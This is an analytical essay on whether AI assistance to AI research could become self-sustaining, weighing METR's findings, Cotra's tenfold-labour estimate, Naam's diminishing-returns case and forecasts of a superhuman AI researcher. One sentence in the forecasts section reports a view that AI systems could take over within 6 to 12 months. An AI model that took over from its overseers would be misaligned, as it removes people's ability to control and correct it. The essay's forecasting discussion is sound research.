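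The evidence on the next stage, from labour to total research effort, has changed less. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without faster compute growth. But a bottleneck that caps progress at several times today's pace would not have shown up yet. The last stage runs from research effort to capability. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 had causes other than AI. If research effort was not growing unusually fast then, each unit of effort must have produced more than before.

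If progress doubled but AI did not supply the labour, then research effort must have been more productive than expected, or hiring or experimental compute must have grown unusually fast. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but thinks it "could still go either way".

### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Cotra draws a stronger conclusion from the same findings. She starts from an estimate that doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times as much research labour. In her estimate, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, and somewhat more is needed because the easy ideas are running out.

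The inference from faster overall progress to faster algorithmic progress is fairly secure. For overall progress to double in speed while physical compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they used to provide half of the growth in effective training compute, and 2.5 times as fast if they provided two-thirds. Cotra extends the range down to two because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

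The step from algorithms to labour is much less secure. Cotra calls her model very simple, and it gives equal weight to labour and experimental compute. The table shows how much research labour the same speed-ups would require with other weights.

| Weight on labour | Algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8 times | 16 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
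| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 times | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |

All these figures use a value of 1 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, tripling the pace takes about 12 times as much labour if σ is 0.83, and no amount of labour can triple it if σ is 0.5. A lower σ or a lower weight on labour makes it less plausible that AI labour caused the acceleration without extra experimental compute.

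The figure of ten looks too low to account for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. After six months it is 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If r is 1, research effort has to grow by a further factor of 2.3 to keep up the new pace, which takes 5.2 times as much labour. This raises the required uplift from about 6 to more than 30, compared with about 14 if r is 2. A figure of ten fits better if the speed-up is at the low end of Cotra's range, if it began very recently, or if r is well above 1. An r well above 1 would also make self-sustaining acceleration more likely, so this weakness in the argument doesn't simply favour the sceptics.

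Cotra stresses how large a tenfold uplift would be. It would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. Giving every researcher a team of ten would achieve less, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one. Anthropic probably could not have achieved a tenfold uplift by hiring any number of people.

### Superintelligence within a year?

If better models keep speeding up researchers, who then produce still better models sooner, the uplift will keep growing. If the acceleration compounds in this way, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain, and she saw only the public version of METR's report. Mowshowitz also gets less than a year to full self-improvement from a naive extrapolation, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress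 could hit a bottleneck.

Cotra's figures let us check whether the condition holds. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour with no extra compute multiplies research effort by √10, or about 3.2. Anthropic gained about 26 points on its own index in the year to October 2026, which was 1.9 times its earlier pace. If that index has roughly the same scale as the ECI, u depends on how recently AI began to help.

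| All the uplift arrived within the last | Points gained in that time | Rise in research effort per point | Above the threshold if r = 1 (15 per cent)? | Above it if r = 1.89 (8 per cent)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26 | 4 per cent | no | no |
| 6 months | 13 | 9 per cent | no | yes |
| 3 months | 6.5 | 18 per cent | yes | yes |

So even a tenfold uplift doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If the uplift built up over the whole year, the average return is lower than the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, partly because the models improved so much. The extrapolation works if most of AI's help arrived in the past few months, or in the past half year if r is high. METR's view that AI's share of the acceleration grew over the year makes the shorter periods more plausible. But nobody outside Anthropic knows the timing well enough to choose between the rows.

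### Did AI really add that much labour?

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's account, but challenges the tenfold figure in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Greenblatt's model implies that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experimental compute, than give up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that the company's researchers would agree.

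OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply the newest models make researchers about 1.3 times as fast. That would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent.

The comparison with Anthropic is not quite fair, because OpenAI's figure measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful for research, while the tenfold figure compares today's models with no AI. OpenAI's answers are more informative about u, which depends on the gain from one model to a better one. A gain of 1.3 times would meet the 15 per cent threshold only if the newest models were less than two ECI points better than GPT-5.2, and they are surely further ahead. The question also makes people think about what they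 would sacrifice, which may discourage exaggeration. Still, a hypothetical trade is hard to judge, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's do.

Experimental compute could explain much of the difference. In Greenblatt's model, if experimental compute grew to twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. The loop would then depend partly on money and would weaken when the company could no longer buy chips faster than before.

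Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which many observers no longer counted among the leaders. Its Gemini 4 models have since closed most of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's released models. If better internal models gave those two companies a decisive research advantage, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Google has enormous compute and may still be behind on unreleased models.

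### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop is much too weak to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates, using the model of Cunningham and colleagues, that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. He argues that impressive AI results hide sharply diminishing returns, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

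That gap is much larger than in the original calibration, where the loop needed to be only 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. A lower weight on labour is enough to explain the difference. If labour has a weight of one-third and staff output rises fourfold over 16 ECI points, the loop would need to be about five times as strong. If output only doubles, which is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the loop would need to be about 11 times as strong.

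Diminishing returns to resources do not settle the question, though, because every side already assumes them. In the calibration, each ECI point takes about 17 per cent more effective training compute than the last. A chart of capability against compute or spending would therefore flatten even during an intelligence explosion, while capability plotted against time could bend upwards because AI would be supplying the extra resources faster and faster. The relevant charts show how much research effort each point of capability adds, and how much capability that effort produces. This objection applies to Naam's broader argument about rising costs, but not to his estimate of the loop's strength, which uses the condition for a self-sustaining speed-up.

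An experiment by METR supports a narrower version of his view. Cunningham and colleagues describe how coding agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain on this task. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars per run, spending more on the same agents produced almost no further progress. The experiment doesn't show how much a better agent would add, which is what u measures.

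In November, after METR's report, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected time horizons with the length of research task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Projections that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI research enters a runaway speed-up in 2027, were more than 110 times too long for both companies.

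A constant gap would matter less than it seems from these numbers. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and METR's time horizons have recently doubled every 131 days, so AI would reach a given horizon on real work less than two years late. A widening gap would be more serious, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, each ECI point will add less and less to real research, and u could fall even while benchmark scores accelerate. But four months is a short record, and companies tend to give better models harder tasks, which would make the measured horizon grow more slowly than the true one.

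In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) gives another reason why u might fall. He expects rapid progress but argues that friction and repeated work increase as companies add more agents and compute, so each round of improvement loses more of its potential gain. He wrote this in March, before METR found no sign of strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts moved sharply after METR's report. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the AI Futures Project's predictions. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). By their definition, AI reaches that level when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers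 without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

One forecast calculates from METR's findings that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, then uses several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match today's 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |
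| AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work that AI does keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of uplift keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most of them extend recent trends at one company, and two rely at least partly on staff estimates. The full model's record is also poor. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a pace this fast by November, and the forecasters have not settled on why it was wrong. When they also require the model to match a pace only 1.2 times as fast in May, it predicts later dates.

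A superhuman AI researcher would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either. Four of the five methods extend a trend until AI can replace researchers, and do not estimate the pace afterwards. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but the model assumes that the software loop can sustain itself. Tadepalli adds that AI could take over AI research without soon matching experts in other fields, because those fields may lack the necessary data. METR's findings do not cover that step.

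Other forecasts vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Forecasters were much more cautious a year earlier, in a METR pilot study from August 2025. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and experienced general forecasters 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

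Few of these forecasts are about self-sustaining acceleration itself. Tadepalli's simulations are, and 49 per cent of their draws met the conditions for it, though that figure is not a probability.

### The assumption that divides them

The main disagreement is about u, the research effort that each ECI point adds. Cunningham and colleagues measure its average since early 2025 and find it too low to sustain the speed-up, and Naam thinks it is lower still. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if u is high now or rises soon. Lifland and colleagues believe u has been rising, because AI's help has recently grown by a larger factor with each point.

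There is good reason to expect the speed-up from each ECI point to rise as AI takes over more tasks. Suppose every research project needs all its tasks done in fixed proportions, and AI does its share instantly. When that share goes from zero to 5 per cent, people finish projects about 5 per cent faster. When it goes from 90 to 95 per cent, the work left to people halves, so they finish projects twice as fast. If each ECI point automated the same share of tasks, later points would therefore speed up research far more than early ones. An average taken while people still did most of the work would understate the later speed-ups.

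The rise could stop for two reasons. First, the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, so each ECI point would automate fewer of them. Second, experiments need compute no matter how few tasks people still do. If the elasticity of substitution σ between labour and compute is well below 1, u will eventually fall towards zero, even in a laboratory with no human researchers.

The two views imply different gains from the next models. If a new model is 10 ECI points better than the last, a constant return of 9 per cent per point means that it multiplies research effort by about 2.4. To meet the threshold with an r of 1, the model would have to multiply effort by about 4.7. A company could look for a difference that large by giving some teams the new model and others the old one, with the same experimental compute.
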